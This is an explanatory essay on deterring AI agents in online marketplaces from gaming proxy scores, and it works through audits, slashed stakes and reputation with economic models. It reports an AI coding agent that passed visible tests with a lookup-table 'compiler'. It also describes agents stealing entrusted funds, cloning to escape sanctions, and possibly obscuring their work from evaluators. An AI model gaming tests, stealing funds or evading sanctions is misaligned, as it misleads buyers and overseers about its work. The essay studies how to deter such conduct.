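# Deterring AI agents from gaming scores: audits, slashed stakes and reputation

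## Proxy scores, gaming and the three deterrents

An AI agent marketplace is an online service where software agents sell work, such as debugging a program or checking it for security holes, to people or to other agents. Most of these agents are large language models (systems that generate text and code) connected to tools for editing files, running programs and making payments. Checking the work usually costs buyers more than the check is worth, so markets pay and rank sellers by a score that stands in for quality. An agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the job. Economic theory and recent engineering proposals offer three deterrents: audits that may expose the gaming, deposits that sellers forfeit if caught, and reputations that are damaged if they are caught.

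*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard, proposes rules for hiring agents over Ethereum, a public blockchain. The client locks the payment in escrow, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator alone decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. The client may act as evaluator, and so may a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves money when its conditions hold. The contract can run whatever checks its author chose, so if it runs a test suite, the provider only has to pass the tests to be paid. The draft provides no arbitration, and it recommends reputation or staking for high-value jobs because a dishonest evaluator could approve or reject anything.

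The buyer wants true quality, meaning code that still works next month on inputs nobody listed in advance. Checking for it requires an expert's time or waiting to see how the code performs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the automated test suite as the only check. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with a different difficulty. Language models write the product listings, and only the seller knows what the product is like. The platform sees only complaints, which come late and include some from buyers whom nobody misled. Even where a proper check exists, its rigour varies. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026), a proposal for rating agents that do software work, describes a range from light automated tests to costly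 expert review.

A proxy score is a measurable quantity, such as a test pass rate or a star rating, that the market uses in place of the quality the buyer wants.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming is raising the proxy score in ways that do not raise true quality. Machine-learning researchers usually use the somewhat looser term "reward hacking".

Zhao and colleagues report an unusually clear case of gaming in their preprint. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with some tests the agent could see and others it could not. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looks up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines,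 which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure wrapped around the agent kept the table because it had the higher visible score. A buyer who ranked offers by visible score would have made the same choice.

Suppose a coding agent sells jobs at a fixed price, and the buyer pays w = 10 if the visible tests pass and nothing otherwise. Honest work costs the agent c = 6, mostly in computing. For simplicity, code that merely satisfies the tests costs nothing, though even a lookup table takes some work to build. The buyer sees all the visible tests pass in both cases, but the agent makes a profit of 4 on an honest job and 10 on a gamed one. Gaming therefore gains the agent 6 per job, which is the cost of the work it skipped.

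Bad work can also get a good score because of an honest error. A programmer who overlooks a bug that the tests do not cover has not gamed the score, because the bug did not raise it. Some databases in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues are harder to classify. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each query command. Each piece passed its own test, but the pieces shared no record of tables and column names, so queries that combined several commands failed. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers' measure counts that 65-point gap as reward hacking, though they add that the agent did not do it deliberately. It looks more like error than gaming, since each piece answers real queries and so adds some quality. But an auditor who only counts failed hidden tests cannot distinguish this database from a partial lookup table, and the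 difference matters to a seller who could lose a large deposit.

Low effort that shows up in the score needs no other deterrent. If the coding agent submits half-finished code and the tests fail, the buyer keeps the 10. The problem arises when the score hides the low effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), uses the standard economic term moral hazard for situations where one party delegates work to another and cannot observe what the other does. Suppose the coding agent spends 3 instead of 6, properly builds everything the visible tests touch, and leaves out the parts of the specification they miss. If it discloses the omissions, the buyer can refuse the job or pay less. If it submits the job as complete, the definition of gaming doesn't quite fit, because the work it did raised both the score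 and the quality. But the agent has the same kind of incentive, though it saves 3 rather than 6, and the same remedies apply.

An agent commits theft when it takes money it holds for someone else. In one worked example in *ERC-8183*, a client hires an agent to swap one digital currency for another and forwards the capital at the start of the job. An agent that keeps the capital has stolen it, whatever its test scores. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a theoretical preprint, models a seller of this kind, who builds up a good record, steals part of the value that clients have entrusted to it, and starts again from a worse position. Gaming a job gains at most the cost of the work, while theft gains more the more the agent holds. An agent can also combine the two. It might game a hundred small jobs to raise its rating, use the rating to attract one large sum, and steal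 that sum. A penalty sized to a gain of 6 would do little to deter the whole scheme.

### Audits, stakes and reputation

An audit is a costly check that compares the work itself with its score or the seller's claims. For the coding agent, it could mean running hidden tests or paying an expert to read the code. Its strength depends on the detection probability, p, which is the chance that someone checks a gamed job, recognises it as gamed and attributes it to the right agent. All three have to happen, so an auditor who opens one job in five and recognises half of the gamed ones among them has a p of at most one in ten. Audits also have a false-positive rate, q, which is the chance that an honest job is punished as a gamed one.

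A stake, S, is a deposit that the agent or its operator posts before working and can lose. Slashing means confiscating some or all of the stake after a finding of misconduct. Staking has a cost even for those who behave honestly, because the money could earn something elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues include this cost in their model and point out that it makes honest operation less attractive.

Reputation is a public record of past conduct that future demand depends on. Gatta and colleagues treat it as a form of capital because a better record brings more and larger jobs, so damage to the record reduces future income. They distinguish a rating's level from its maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind it. A five-star rating based on three jobs will attract less business than one based on a thousand.

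ERC-8004, another proposed Ethereum standard, defines one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback about them and one where they can request independent verification of their work. The standard's contracts have been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a preprint on payments to agents.

The deterrents make gaming unprofitable when the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the loss that follows, exceeds the gain. The coding agent gains 6 by gaming, so if p is one in ten, the loss has to exceed 60. That loss can come from a slashed stake, lost future income, or both, but neither deters gaming if p is zero. The comparison is exact only when honest jobs never draw the penalty. False positives take money from honest agents, which narrows the difference between the expected penalties for gaming and for honest work. The deterrence condition is the inequality under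 which honest work pays at least as well as gaming once such complications are included.

The reasoning goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an economic analysis of crime that the National Bureau of Economic Research reprinted as Becker (1974). Becker supposed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He meant the argument to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder, and denied that it required perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation".

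In Becker's account, a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment both deter offenders. Halving the chance and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged only for people who are neutral towards risk, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. People who like risk respond more to the chance, and people who dislike it respond more to the punishment. An operator with thousands of small jobs is probably close to neutral because its wins and losses average out, but a newcomer with all its capital in one stake probably is not. Becker also weighed the cost of catching and punishing offenders against the harm that enforcement prevents, and concluded that the best policy usually leaves some offences unpunished. A market faces the same trade-off because audits cost money too.

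### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' guide to that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. He defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In the guide's example, the owner of a piano and a potential buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. The owner does best to name more than the piano is worth to her, because this pushes the price up and costs her almost nothing in lost sales. This rule is therefore not incentive compatible. *Mechanism design theory*, the prize's companion page, explains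 that a rule is incentive compatible when truthful reporting is the optimal choice for each participant.

The designer cannot see or control what participants do in private and can only set the rules and payments. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a miner whose employer cannot watch him work. The miner finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because gold is difficult to fake. The coding agent already works for a bonus, the 10 it receives when the tests pass, but a passing result is easy to fake.

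In an agent market, the message is the submitted work and the implied claim that it meets the specification. The outcome is the payment, the return or slashing of the stake, and the entry on the public record. A rule linking messages to outcomes makes honesty the agent's best choice if an agent that cares only about its own earnings would still do the work. Yang and colleagues apply the same standard, under which the penalty in a truthful mechanism makes honesty the seller's best response. They distinguish this from obedience, which was unreliable in their simulations. Language models told to be honest kept inventing product features.

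Agents must also be willing to join the market, so an honest agent must earn at least as much inside it as outside. This is the participation constraint. If the coding agent could make 3 per job elsewhere, its honest profit of 4 can absorb at most 1 per job in costs from idle capital and mistaken penalties. Enormous stakes and careless auditing might therefore stop gaming only because all participants leave the market.

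### The agent and its operator

A penalty deters only if it reaches someone who can change future behavior. The agent is the software that does the job, and the operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and owns its money. When a market slashes a stake, the operator loses money. The loss doesn't affect how the software that wrote the lookup table behaves unless the operator changes the software, or its training and instructions already make it take such losses into account.

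The operator may not have wanted the agent to game the score. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a preprint on tracing agents to the people behind them, describes harm from well-meaning operators whose agents misread a goal or pursue it too far. An operator who tells the coding agent to get the tests passing as cheaply as possible may never learn about the lookup table. A fine can still give this operator a reason to switch to another model, read the logs, or run extra tests before delivery, but it deters gaming only as far as these measures can prevent it.

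Legal scholars disagree about whether this is enough. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite Jack Balkin's position that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They reply that capable agents will sometimes do harm without asking or telling any human, so law should also impose sanctions that set back the agent's own goals. Their scheme needs both "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, and "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thick identification is far harder for AI systems than for humans, they write, because an AI's goals are not attached to a single body. For small coding jobs, thin identity would deter much of the gaming, because an operator who keeps paying penalties for an agent's gaming has a strong reason to replace the agent. The case for thick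 identity is stronger where agents run for months with little supervision, but it depends on sanctions changing the agents' behavior as predicted.

Many markets lack even thin identity. An ERC-8004 entry records the blockchain address that controls an agent, but Gatta and colleagues stress that the address need not belong to a verified person. One party can run many accounts that pose as independent participants, known as Sybil identities. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain fresh credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm start a "phoenix company" to escape its liabilities. An operator that switches accounts still loses a slashed stake, but it leaves its bad reputation behind. If a new account can earn equal standing in a week, the operator loses roughly a week of the better business that standing brings.

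## Why paying on a score produces gaming

A payment that depends on a score rewards whatever raises the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard economic account of the consequences. Earlier models dealt with how large a bonus should be for an employee with a single task, when bonuses encourage effort but also make income risky. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employee has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus on the measurable tasks makes the employee work harder, but it also draws attention away from the rest.

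Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills that the exams cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography students answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Drilling basic skills still teaches students something, but handing out answers is gaming because it raises their scores without teaching them anything.

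### The multitask model

In the formal model, an agent decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a cost that depends on the whole combination. The principal, meaning the employer or buyer, receives the benefit but sees only noisy signals of the effort. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of each signal. The agent raises each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. The principal, who knows this, chooses the rates that maximise the joint surplus, which is the benefit minus the cost of effort and the cost of the risk that noisy pay imposes on the agent. The fixed sum only determines how the two split this surplus.

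Suppose the exam measures basic skills perfectly and nothing measures the rest of a teacher's work. The model's formula for the best bonus per unit of basic skills then reduces to

b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of one more unit of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of everything else. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs and is the amount of other teaching that one more unit of basic skills displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.2 and the ratio is a half, the best bonus is 0.4, even though basic skills are worth 1 and the exam measures them without error. If the ratio is 1, the formula gives −0.2. But a teacher can usually lower scores with no effort, so a negative bonus would only encourage teachers to do that, and the school should pay no bonus. Where the two kinds of teaching support each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed 1.

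Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme example of a home remodelling job. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's care, and the job is worthless without care. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other. Any bonus for punctuality therefore leads the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why deadline clauses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

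The fixed wage works because the model assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will spend that effort as the client asks. Some employees behave this way, but an anonymous operator who pays for computing by the minute would earn more by collecting the fixed fee and delivering as little as possible. A fixed fee is therefore a poor remedy in an agent market unless something else keeps the operator honest.

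Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay on something other than the principal's objective. In his model, the agent knows things about the circumstances of each job that the principal does not. He showed that these contracts generally fail to produce the best effort, even when the agent is risk-neutral, and that how far they fall short depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

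Suppose half of a coding agent's jobs come with tests that match what the buyer needs, and half come with tests copied from an old project. Each unit of effort adds one point to the score on any job, but it adds one unit of quality only on the well-tested jobs. Effort e costs the agent e²/2. Ideally the agent would put in one unit of effort on each well-tested job and none on the rest, for an average surplus of 0.25 per job. The agent can tell the jobs apart, but pay per point gives it no reason to treat them differently. The buyer does best by halving the pay per point from 1 to 0.5, which gives an average surplus of only 0.125. The agent hasn't cheated on any of these jobs, but on half of them it has worked to raise a score that had nothing to do with quality.

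### A small market with numbers

Gaming in the strict sense also requires an activity that raises only the score. Let the score be e + m, where e is real effort and m is gaming. The buyer values quality, which equals e. The agent is paid b per point, and its costs are e²/2 for effort and m²/(2γ) for gaming, where γ measures how easy gaming is. Unlike in the earlier example of the coding agent, gaming costs something here.

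The agent maximises b(e + m) − e²/2 − m²/(2γ) by expanding each activity until the next unit costs b, so e = b and m = γb. If γ is 1.5 and the buyer pays b = 1, the full value of a unit of quality, the agent chooses e = 1 and m = 1.5. The score is then 2.5, while true quality is 1.

The total surplus is the value of the quality minus the agent's costs, since the pay only moves money between the two sides. Quality is worth 1, effort costs 0.5 and gaming costs 0.75, so the surplus is −0.25, and the two sides together would be better off without the job. The agent still makes a profit of 1.25, and the buyer loses 1.5. A buyer who understood this could charge an entry fee or offer less up front, but that would only change who bears the loss.

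Honest effort doesn't fall in this version, because gaming uses separate resources. The loss is the resources the agent spends on gaming. Losses can be larger when gaming also replaces useful work, as with the teacher's test preparation and the agent that submitted a lookup table instead of a compiler.

### Weaker pay or an expected penalty

One remedy is to pay less per point. At a pay rate of b, the surplus is b − (1 + γ)b²/2, which is highest at b = 1/(1 + γ). When γ is 1.5, the best rate is 0.4, at which the agent supplies 0.4 of effort and 0.6 of gaming, and the surplus is 0.2. Paying less turns a loss into a gain, but the buyer gets less than half the quality, and most of the score still comes from gaming.

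Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that costly manipulation can take the place of noise in their theory and lead to the same pay. The small market is an example. In their model with a single task of this kind, the best rate is 1/(1 + rσ²), where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Replacing rσ² with γ gives the small market's formula. An easily gamed score therefore calls for a low rate, as a very noisy one does, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Prendergast (1999), a survey of research on incentives in firms, predicts that complex jobs will typically not have explicit performance contracts, because they offer so many ways to shift effort towards whatever the contract rewards.

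Paying less for a high score can also make the score more informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses people who differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the judgment. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about people's ability to game and less about their natural behavior. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) applies the same distinction to web search, where a site's position can reflect its relevance or its owners' skill and willingness to optimise for search engines. In the small market, suppose a second seller has a γ of 0.5. At b = 1, the two sellers deliver identical quality but score 2.5 and 1.5. At b = 0.4, they score 1.0 and 0.6, so the misleading gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

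The other remedy is to fine the agent F for each unit of gaming that is detected, which happens with probability p. Gaming then earns b − pF per unit instead of b, so the agent chooses m = γ(b − pF), or zero if that is negative. Gaming stops once pF is at least b. The buyer can then pay the full b = 1 again, effort returns to 1, and the surplus is 0.5 before the cost of audits. If p is one in ten, F has to be at least 10. How high p can be depends on the market's audits, and what the operator has at stake limits F.

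A penalty too small to stop gaming is still useful. If pF is 0.5, the best pay per point is 0.7 and the surplus is 0.425. The fine does not reduce the surplus because it transfers money between the parties.

| Pay per point (b) | Expected penalty (pF) | True quality (e) | Gaming (m) | Score | Surplus before audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
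| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.425 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The score is 1.0 whenever the buyer sets the best pay for the current penalty, even though true quality ranges from 0.4 to 1. A buyer who saw only scores would think the penalty had no effect.

Full deterrence adds 0.3 to the surplus that weaker pay alone achieves, so it is worthwhile only if audits cost less than 0.3 per job. Half the expected penalty adds 0.225, or three quarters as much. If halving the detection probability also halves the audit cost, a market may do best to tolerate a little gaming, as Becker's analysis of crime would suggest, and keep pay slightly below the full value of quality.

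### Would a better metric do instead?

A market could also make the score harder to game, for example by hiding the test files from the agent. In the small market, cutting γ from 1.5 to 0.5 raises the best pay per point from 0.4 to about 0.67 and the surplus from 0.2 to about 0.33. Gaming falls from 0.6 to about 0.33, even though the agent earns more per point. But this buyer knows how much the score can be gamed and sets the pay in advance, whereas prices in a marketplace often depend on what clients believe about a score.

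In the theoretical working paper *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) find that the effect of making a metric less gameable depends on how the market turns evaluations into rewards. Where evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms, a partial improvement increases gaming if and only if gameable variation dominates the metric. Before the improvement, buyers largely ignored the score because they knew it was unreliable. Afterward they trust it more, and their trust rises faster than the scope for gaming falls. Where evaluations allocate a fixed number of places by rank, an improvement always reduces average gaming.

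A much simpler calculation than their model reproduces the pattern. Let the score be true quality plus θ times a gameable part, so that a smaller θ means a cleaner metric, and suppose the two parts vary equally across sellers and independently of each other. A buyer who estimates quality from the score should raise the estimate by 1/(1 + θ²) for each extra point. One more unit of gaming adds θ points, so it raises the price by θ/(1 + θ²). If the market only ranks sellers, the effect of those θ points depends on their size relative to the spread of scores, and that ratio is θ/√(1 + θ²).

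| Weight of gaming in the score (θ) | Buyers' trust per point | Gain from gaming when scores set prices | Gain from gaming when scores set ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The metric gets cleaner down the table. When scores set prices, the gain from gaming rises as θ falls to 1, then shrinks as θ falls further, so a market that lowers θ from 3 to 1 and stops there makes gaming more attractive. When scores set ranks, trust in the scores doesn't affect the gain, because discounting everyone's score equally leaves the order unchanged. A cleaner metric bunches the scores together, so each extra point moves an agent up more places, but gaming produces fewer points. The second effect is larger, so the gain falls. The two gain columns use different units and show only the direction of change.

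A directory that features its ten highest-rated agents resembles the rank market, while a marketplace where clients offer more to better-rated agents resembles the price market. Many platforms would do both. Gans and Kominers also find that some gaming can improve the matching of sellers to places, depending on how the prizes vary with rank, so a perfect metric is not always best even for sorting.

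Low-cost gaming is still harmful under ranks and thresholds. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a preprint, models agents who move up and down through levels by meeting a threshold at each one, either by improving or by gaming. When the cost of gaming is low enough compared with the cost of improving, no sequence of thresholds encourages any improvement. In one simulation, the cutoff for gaming's cost was 28% of the cost of honest improvement. A market below the cutoff would have to raise the cost of gaming, which it could do with an expected penalty.

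### Is gaming inevitable?

In the preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim that any optimised AI agent will neglect the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. They call this a structural equilibrium, meaning that it follows from the agent's incentives and fixing individual bugs will not remove it. In their model, a task has N aspects of quality and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. It gives each aspect some weight because the buyer values it, and gives the covered aspects extra weight because the evaluation rewards them.

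Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered aspect than would be best for the buyer, and puts in strictly less whenever both amounts are above zero. They also prove that the buyer ends up worse off than under the best division of effort, and they present the argument as an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. The argument holds, but it requires an evaluation that gives some aspects no weight at all, not just a finite one. A single number that added up every aspect in the buyer's own proportions would lead the agent to the best division, even though K would be 1. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that one overall score can steer the agent in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is right. In practice, nobody can compute such a number cheaply.

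The model also has no audits or fines, and it covers only one period, so reputation plays no part. An occasional audit that checks an aspect the evaluation omits, and penalises neglect of it, gives the agent some incentive to attend to it. The proof therefore applies to a fixed evaluation that omits some aspects, and does not show that deterrence must fail.

Wang and Huang regard their "distortion index" as the main practical advance, because developers could calculate it before releasing an agent. The index for each aspect is the agent's weight on it divided by the buyer's. They claim to have proved that if effort is equally productive everywhere, the agent overinvests in any covered aspect with an index above 1. This is false in general, because the effort budget is fixed, so more effort on one aspect leaves less for the others. If the buyer values three aspects equally, their indices are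 1.1, 2 and 0.5, and quality is the square root of effort, the buyer would do best with a third of the effort on each. The agent puts only about 22% into the aspect with an index of 1.1. The index is still useful for finding uncovered aspects, which always score lowest on it.

Their second main proposition concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five aspects per tool would cover up to 50 of the 55 but at most 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share shrinks towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conclude that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. For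 this step they assume that distortion always rises as coverage falls, but the proposition they cite, their first, does not establish that. Counting aspects also gives a rare clash between two tools the same weight as whether the program works.

They also claim that better evaluation and better training of the agent's own goals reinforce each other, but they support this only with an intuition. They leave experiments to future work, including a test of whether the same model neglects more when it has more tools.

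The agent in these propositions neglects some aspects of the job, but all of its effort produces some kind of quality. Wang and Huang discuss effort that only misleads the evaluator, like m in the small market, in a separate part of the paper that they label as conjecture. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, an agent will start using resources to make its work harder to assess. Over some range, more capable agents could then leave the buyer worse off, which they call a "capability trap". They expect this threshold because extra productive effort brings diminishing returns while the payoff from misleading the evaluator keeps growing. They have not shown that the two curves cross only once, and the conjecture also assumes that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents become more capable.

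## Posted stakes and how large they must be

A penalty deters gaming only if the market can collect it. Fines are hard to collect from anonymous operators, who may have emptied or abandoned their accounts by the time they are fined. A stake avoids this because the market already holds the money when the job starts. On a blockchain, a smart contract can hold the deposit and carry out the slashing, so the market needs neither a court nor the operator's name.

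Withholding payment doesn't need a court either, but the agent can lose only its fee. If an audit exposes a gamed job before the buyer pays, the coding agent from the earlier examples doesn't receive its fee of 10. Because it spent nothing on the work, it is as well off as if it had stayed idle, whereas losing a stake can leave it worse off.

People also confuse staking with escrow, in which a third party holds money until the job ends. That money can come from the client or the provider. Under the ERC-8183 draft standard, it is the client's payment, so the provider risks only its fee. Some papers on staked advertising use "escrow" for a deposit that the seller makes and can lose, which is a stake.

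A market's rules must also specify what happens to slashed money. It can be destroyed, paid to the buyer as compensation, or given to whoever exposed the gaming. The agent loses the same amount in each case, but anyone who profits from a conviction has a reason to accuse honest agents. This is one argument for making auditors post stakes too.

### The smallest stake that deters gaming

The coding agent earns w = 10 per job, and honest work costs it c = 6. Gaming costs it nothing. With probability p, an audit catches a gamed job, and the agent then loses both its pay and its stake S. An honest job earns w − c. A gamed job earns w if it escapes detection and loses S if it doesn't, which averages w − p(w + S). Honest work therefore pays at least as well as gaming when

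p(w + S) ≥ c.

If p is 0.1, the pay and the stake together must total at least 60. The pay is 10, so the stake must be at least 50, five times the pay. Without a stake, p would have to be at least 0.6. At a stake of exactly 50, honest and gamed jobs both earn 4 on average, so a slightly larger stake would be safer.

The required stake depends on how much the agent saves by gaming. If building a lookup table costs the agent 1, gaming saves it 5 instead of 6, and a stake of 40 is enough.

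The formula also assumes that the buyer can still withhold payment when the audit finishes. *TAO* (2025), a preprint, models a provider that might secretly run a smaller and cheaper neural network than the one the customer paid for. In its model, a provider that gets caught loses its deposit but keeps its reward, so only the deposit deters cheating. Under that rule, the coding agent would have to stake 60. This version suits markets where defects are found only after payment.

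Because the required stake depends on 1/p, a small error in estimating a low p can change the stake greatly. If a market sets the stake at 50 believing that p is 0.1, and p is really 0.05, the expected penalty is 3, half of what the agent gains by gaming. *AgentCity* (2026), a preprint proposing rules for agent economies, sets its minimum stake with a similar inequality and uses a different detection probability for each level of verification. For one level, it estimates a probability between 0.33 and 0.67. The coding agent would need a stake of about 8 at 0.33 but none at 0.67, because losing its pay would be enough to deter it. For attacks that tamper with the timing of a task, the paper's estimates range from about zero, where no stake would be enough, to over 0.90, depending on how thorough the checks are.

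Designers have no settled method for choosing how large a stake should be. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper on institutions for autonomous agents, lists how best to calibrate slashing as a topic for future research.

### Mistaken slashing and idle capital

Audits sometimes condemn honest work. If an honest job loses its pay and stake with probability q, its average profit falls to w − c − q(w + S). The deterrence condition becomes

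(p − q)(w + S) ≥ c.

Deterrence depends on the difference between p, the probability that a gamed job is penalized, and q, the probability that an honest one is. If the two were equal, the penalty would give the agent no reason to prefer honest work. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.02, the pay and stake must total 75, so the stake rises from 50 to 65.

The larger stake also makes each mistake more expensive. An honest agent now loses 1.5 per job on average to mistaken slashing, which reduces its profit from 4 to 2.5. It also has to tie up 65. If this costs k per unit staked for each job, and the agent could earn nothing outside the market, it will take part only if

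w − c − q(w + S) − kS ≥ 0.

The capital cost doesn't appear in the deterrence condition, because the agent pays it whether it works honestly or games the score. It affects only whether the agent joins.

Even if capital costs nothing, a workable stake may not exist. Deterrence requires w + S to be at least c/(p − q). With the smallest stake that achieves this, the honest agent's profit is w − c·p/(p − q), so honest agents stay only if

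w ≥ c·p/(p − q).

When p is 0.05 and q is 0.02, the right-hand side is exactly 10. The stake has to be 190, and the honest agent expects to lose 4 per job to mistaken slashing, which is its whole profit. Any capital cost would then drive honest agents out of the market. A smaller stake would leave them a profit, but gaming would pay better than honest work.

| Detection probability (p) | False-positive rate (q) | Stake needed | Honest profit before capital cost | Highest capital cost (k) an honest agent can bear |
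|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 23.3 | 3.33 | 14.3% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 50 | 4.00 | 8.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 65 | 2.50 | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 110 | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 190 | 0 | 0% |

The buyer could reopen the market by paying more, which would in effect compensate honest agents for the auditor's mistakes. At 12 per job, with p and q as in the last row, the stake would be 188 and the honest agent would make 2 before capital costs.

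An agent that could make 3 per job elsewhere leaves sooner. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.02, mistaken slashing costs it 1.5, and it can afford to lose only 1. To keep it, the market would have to raise p to at least 0.14 without making more mistakes, and even then nothing would be left to cover the cost of capital.

*TAO* includes both kinds of condition but leaves out the cost of capital. It concludes that a suitable penalty always exists if detection is more likely than false accusation and the deposit is large enough, but it overlooks its own participation condition, which caps the penalty unless the reward rises with it. The oversight may matter little in practice, because the auditor can rerun the provider's computation. In tests that compared results against error limits measured on real hardware, the dispute process never accused an honest provider.

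An auditor can't check whether code is good by rerunning it in this way. Slashing stakes for failed hidden tests would also punish apparently honest errors, like the database case that Zhao and colleagues describe. *AgentCity*'s default rule also seems to punish honest failures, because it slashes the full stake when a mission aborts through the agent's fault.

Capital cost depends largely on how long the market holds the stake. An operator that can withdraw its stake after a week loses none of it for a bug found after a month. If capital costs 12% a year and the market holds each stake for a month, the capital cost per unit of stake, k, is about 0.01. A stake of 65 then costs 0.65 per job, and the honest agent's profit falls from 2.5 to 1.85.

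Operators may find it harder to raise the capital for stakes than to pay for it. An agent that finishes ten jobs a day, with each stake held for 30 days, has 300 stakes outstanding. At 65 each, they total 19,500, while the agent makes 25 a day before capital costs. A new operator would therefore need to start with 780 days' worth of that profit. Large firms could manage this more easily than small ones, so high stakes may reduce competition as well as gaming.

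### Rare audits and very large penalties

Becker's trade-off between the chance and the size of a punishment suggests that a market could check almost no jobs, and so spend almost nothing on audits, if it made the penalty enormous. If audits never flag honest work, honest agents keep their stakes, and a stake of 5,990 would deter the coding agent even if audits caught only one gamed job in a thousand.

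The first obstacle is limited wealth. An operator with only 30 cannot lose 5,990, whatever the penalty. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, in which people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause have too little reason to avoid it. A stake makes the limit visible in advance but doesn't remove it. If the coding agent can post only 30, it has 40 at risk including its pay, so p must be at least 0.15, or 0.17 with a false-positive rate of 0.02.

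A market could turn away agents that cannot post the full amount, but this would also exclude honest newcomers. A sponsor could instead post the remainder for a fee, and would then have a reason to check the agent's work. The agent would still risk only its pay and the 30 it posted itself, so sponsorship deters gaming only if the sponsor detects some of it or can punish the agent in other ways.

Large penalties also make mistakes more harmful to honest agents, though how much depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose auditors check one job in five, recognise half of the gamed jobs they check and wrongly penalise a tenth of the honest ones. This gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.02, as before. If they check only one job in a thousand, both probabilities fall by a factor of 200, and the required stake rises to 14,990. The honest agent's average loss is still 1.5 per job, but it now comes as one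 loss of 15,000 in about every 10,000 jobs. A firm with thousands of agents could absorb that loss. A small operator would go bankrupt, so it might reasonably decide not to take the work.

If the mistakes come from somewhere else, such as false complaints by buyers, q stays the same when the market audits less. The gap between p and q then narrows, the average loss to honest agents grows, and the market closes well before audits become very rare. The same happens if the market still audits one job in five but its auditors get worse at recognising gaming. If they recognise only a quarter of the gamed jobs they check, p falls to 0.05 while q stays at 0.02, and honest work earns nothing.

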